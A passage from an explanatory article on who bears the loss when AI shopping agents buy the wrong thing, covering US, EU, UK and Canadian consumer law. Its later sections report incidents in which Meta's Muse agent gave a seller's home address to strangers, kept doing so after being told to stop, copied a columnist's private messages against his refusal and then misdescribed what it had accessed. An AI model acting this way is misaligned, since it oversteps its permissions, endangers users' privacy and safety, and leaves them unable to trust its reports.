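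Ragsdale's claim about distraction is also too strong. Position on the page and the shop's badge swayed agents in the experiments, so sellers could still pay to influence them. His prediction seems more plausible for websites that sell information, since an agent can read an article without anyone seeing the advertisements next to it.

### When the agent buys the wrong thing

US law had rules for "electronic agents" long before personal agents existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, uses the term for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew about it. The federal E-Sign Act, passed a year later, requires the program's action to be legally attributable to the person it binds. A user who taps to approve Muse's order for the wrong headphones has almost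 certainly bought them.

The 1999 act lets an individual cancel some mistaken orders, but only if she made the error herself while dealing with someone else's electronic agent. For example, she might type 11 instead of 1 into a shop's automated order form that gives her no chance to correct it. To cancel, she has to notify the seller promptly and return the goods unused. The exception doesn't cover errors by her own agent. For those, she would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which rarely helps a buyer if the seller had no reason to suspect a mistake.

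The word "agent" is misleading here. A human agent, such as a broker, owes the client loyalty and generally can't take a secret payment from the other side. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, which US courts often follow, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. An instrument can't owe anyone loyalty, and it is unsettled whether the company that made it does. The Ninth Circuit similarly called Perplexity's assistant a tool. That reading helped Perplexity against Amazon, but it also suggests that anything the tool buys is the user's purchase.

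A user might still sue the agent's maker. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop or use an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system acted autonomously. But the user would have to prove that the company was at fault and caused her loss, and that takes a lot of work for a purchase as small as a pair of headphones.

Her card company is the more practical place to complain. Under the federal Truth in Lending Act and its Regulation Z, a credit cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorized use. But use counts as unauthorized only if the person who made the purchase had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder got no benefit from it. A cardholder who gave Muse her card and told it to shop will struggle to meet that test.

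If the goods never came or weren't what the seller agreed to deliver, she can also dispute the charge by writing to the card company within 60 days of the statement. A dispute may help if the battery lasts 25 hours instead of the advertised 40 and she refuses to keep the headphones. It won't help if the headphones match the listing but pinch, or if she paid $105 when another shop charged $100.

The hardest case is an agent that ignores its instructions, perhaps by spending $190 when the user set a limit of $150. The user can argue that she never authorized the purchase. The shop will reply that it received a valid card from something that appeared to have her permission. She can avoid the argument by using a card whose limit the bank enforces.

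US law gives no general right to return something bought online, so a buyer who simply doesn't like the headphones depends on the shop's policy. The agents in the a16z test were sensible to choose the seller with better return terms.

Buyers in the European Union are better off because the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 gives them 14 days after delivery to cancel most online purchases without giving a reason. The shop refunds the price and standard delivery, though the buyer usually pays to send the goods back. A buyer can therefore return uncomfortable headphones even if an agent chose them. The directive's right to cancel doesn't cover plane tickets or hotel rooms for particular dates, and agents spend the most on travel.

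EU law also requires businesses to disclose clearly when a seller has paid for a higher position in search results. Lawmakers had lists of results in mind, and it is less clear how the rule applies to an agent that returns a single product. New EU rules on product liability treat software as a product and cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They provide compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for overpaying.

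Britain's Competition and Markets Authority published guidance in March 2026 for businesses that use AI agents with consumers. It holds a business responsible for what its agent does, much as for an employee, even if another company built the agent. The authority can fine businesses up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. Responsibility is easiest to assign when the agent is a shop's own chatbot. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal also held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about a discount. A personal agent is a harder case because it deals with the shop on the consumer's behalf. But its maker also has consumers as customers, so the maker could well break the same law by hiding a commission that affected the agent's recommendations.

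### A stranger comes for the keyboard

An agent can cause harm that a refund can't repair. In late September, Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let an AI agent, Muse, handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (Sataua, 2026) describes how Muse agreed on a price with a buyer, gave him Robb's home address and arranged a pickup. When the buyer arrived, Muse told him from Robb's account, "Yep, I'm here!" Robb didn't know anyone was coming. According to ifanr's *Muse 帮我卖键盘，顺便把我家地址也「卖」了* (2026), the buyer had brought his wife and daughter and waited 20 minutes before giving up.

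The basic facts are well supported, since Robb posted screenshots of the conversation and Meta contacted him to discuss what had gone wrong. It is less certain that Muse exceeded its permissions. While Meta was still investigating, Sood (2026) wrote in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Muse might have acted on authorization it already had. Robb had entered a pickup address and separately turned on automatic replies, which he thought would only answer buyers' questions. Muse later told him that it had wrongly treated the two together as permission to share the address and had never asked for his consent.

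This confession isn't worth much as evidence, because Muse has been wrong about its own behavior before. Jason Aten, a columnist at *Inc.*, refused to give it access to his private messages, ifanr reports. When it later seemed to know what was in them, it told him it had seen only notification previews. Aten found that it had copied more than 187,000 message records from his Mac. Meta called Muse's explanation a hallucination. (TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* also covers the case.)

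Robb's own follow-up test is more convincing because it doesn't depend on what the original settings allowed. He told Muse to stop giving out his address, then had friends message it about the listing. By his account, Muse sent the address to five people despite that instruction.

Meta had promised at launch that Muse would ask for approval before sensitive actions and keep a full record of what it did, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only*. The technology site SiliconANGLE explains that the Sentinel, a separate agent that checks what Muse sends out, first looks for an existing policy that allows the action and asks the user only if it finds none. Perhaps the Sentinel treated automatic replies as such a policy and let the address through, which would explain why Muse never asked Robb despite having an approval system. Shoppers face the same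 risk if they approve a whole category of purchases in advance without realizing how much it covers.

Canada's federal privacy law requires meaningful consent before a company discloses personal information, and turning on a single setting for automatic replies looks like weak consent to sharing a home address. The United States has no equivalent general law, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that break their own privacy promises. In the EU, people can claim compensation for a privacy violation even if they lost no money.

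Prevention matters more than compensation here, because a stranger who learns an address can't be made to forget it. Information given to an agent is also hard to withdraw. Sataua notes that users can stop Dots and ChatGPT from sharing memories, but they have to ask OpenAI separately to delete what the agent has already received.
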